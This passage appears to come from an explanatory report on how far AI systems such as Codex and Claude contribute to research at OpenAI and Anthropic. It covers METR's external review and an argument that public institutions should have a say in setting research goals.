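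More recent statements are similar but less confident about the future. According to the November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October, but humans "remain a core part of the AI research loop". Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports where the company's researchers said their main ideas came from. Those working on the first stage of training credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and one researcher credited it with key insights. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) quotes another researcher,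 who thinks he is still better than the AI at judging which ideas deserve attention but is not at all sure this will last.

An AI system can suggest ideas without setting research priorities. Codex, for example, could supply every insight behind a new model while people decided which model to build. Anthropic claims that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. According to Infobae, this means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, so a person has still stated the aim. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how well people oversee the company's agents and how it allocates computing power. Figures on computing power would show which work a laboratory treats as important, but not whether a person or a system decided that.

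Outside evidence is limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Anthropic removed a good deal from the published version. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the removed details could help others speed up.

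When OpenAI says that people set its priorities, it means people at OpenAI. Heidari and Mohseni would give authority over the goals of research to public institutions and the communities that research affects. A laboratory could truthfully report that its staff made every important decision and still not meet their standard. If most researchers depend on AI systems from a few companies, those companies' design decisions will also make some questions easier to pursue than others. For this reason, Heidari and Mohseni want funders to support open or publicly governed models for scientific use.
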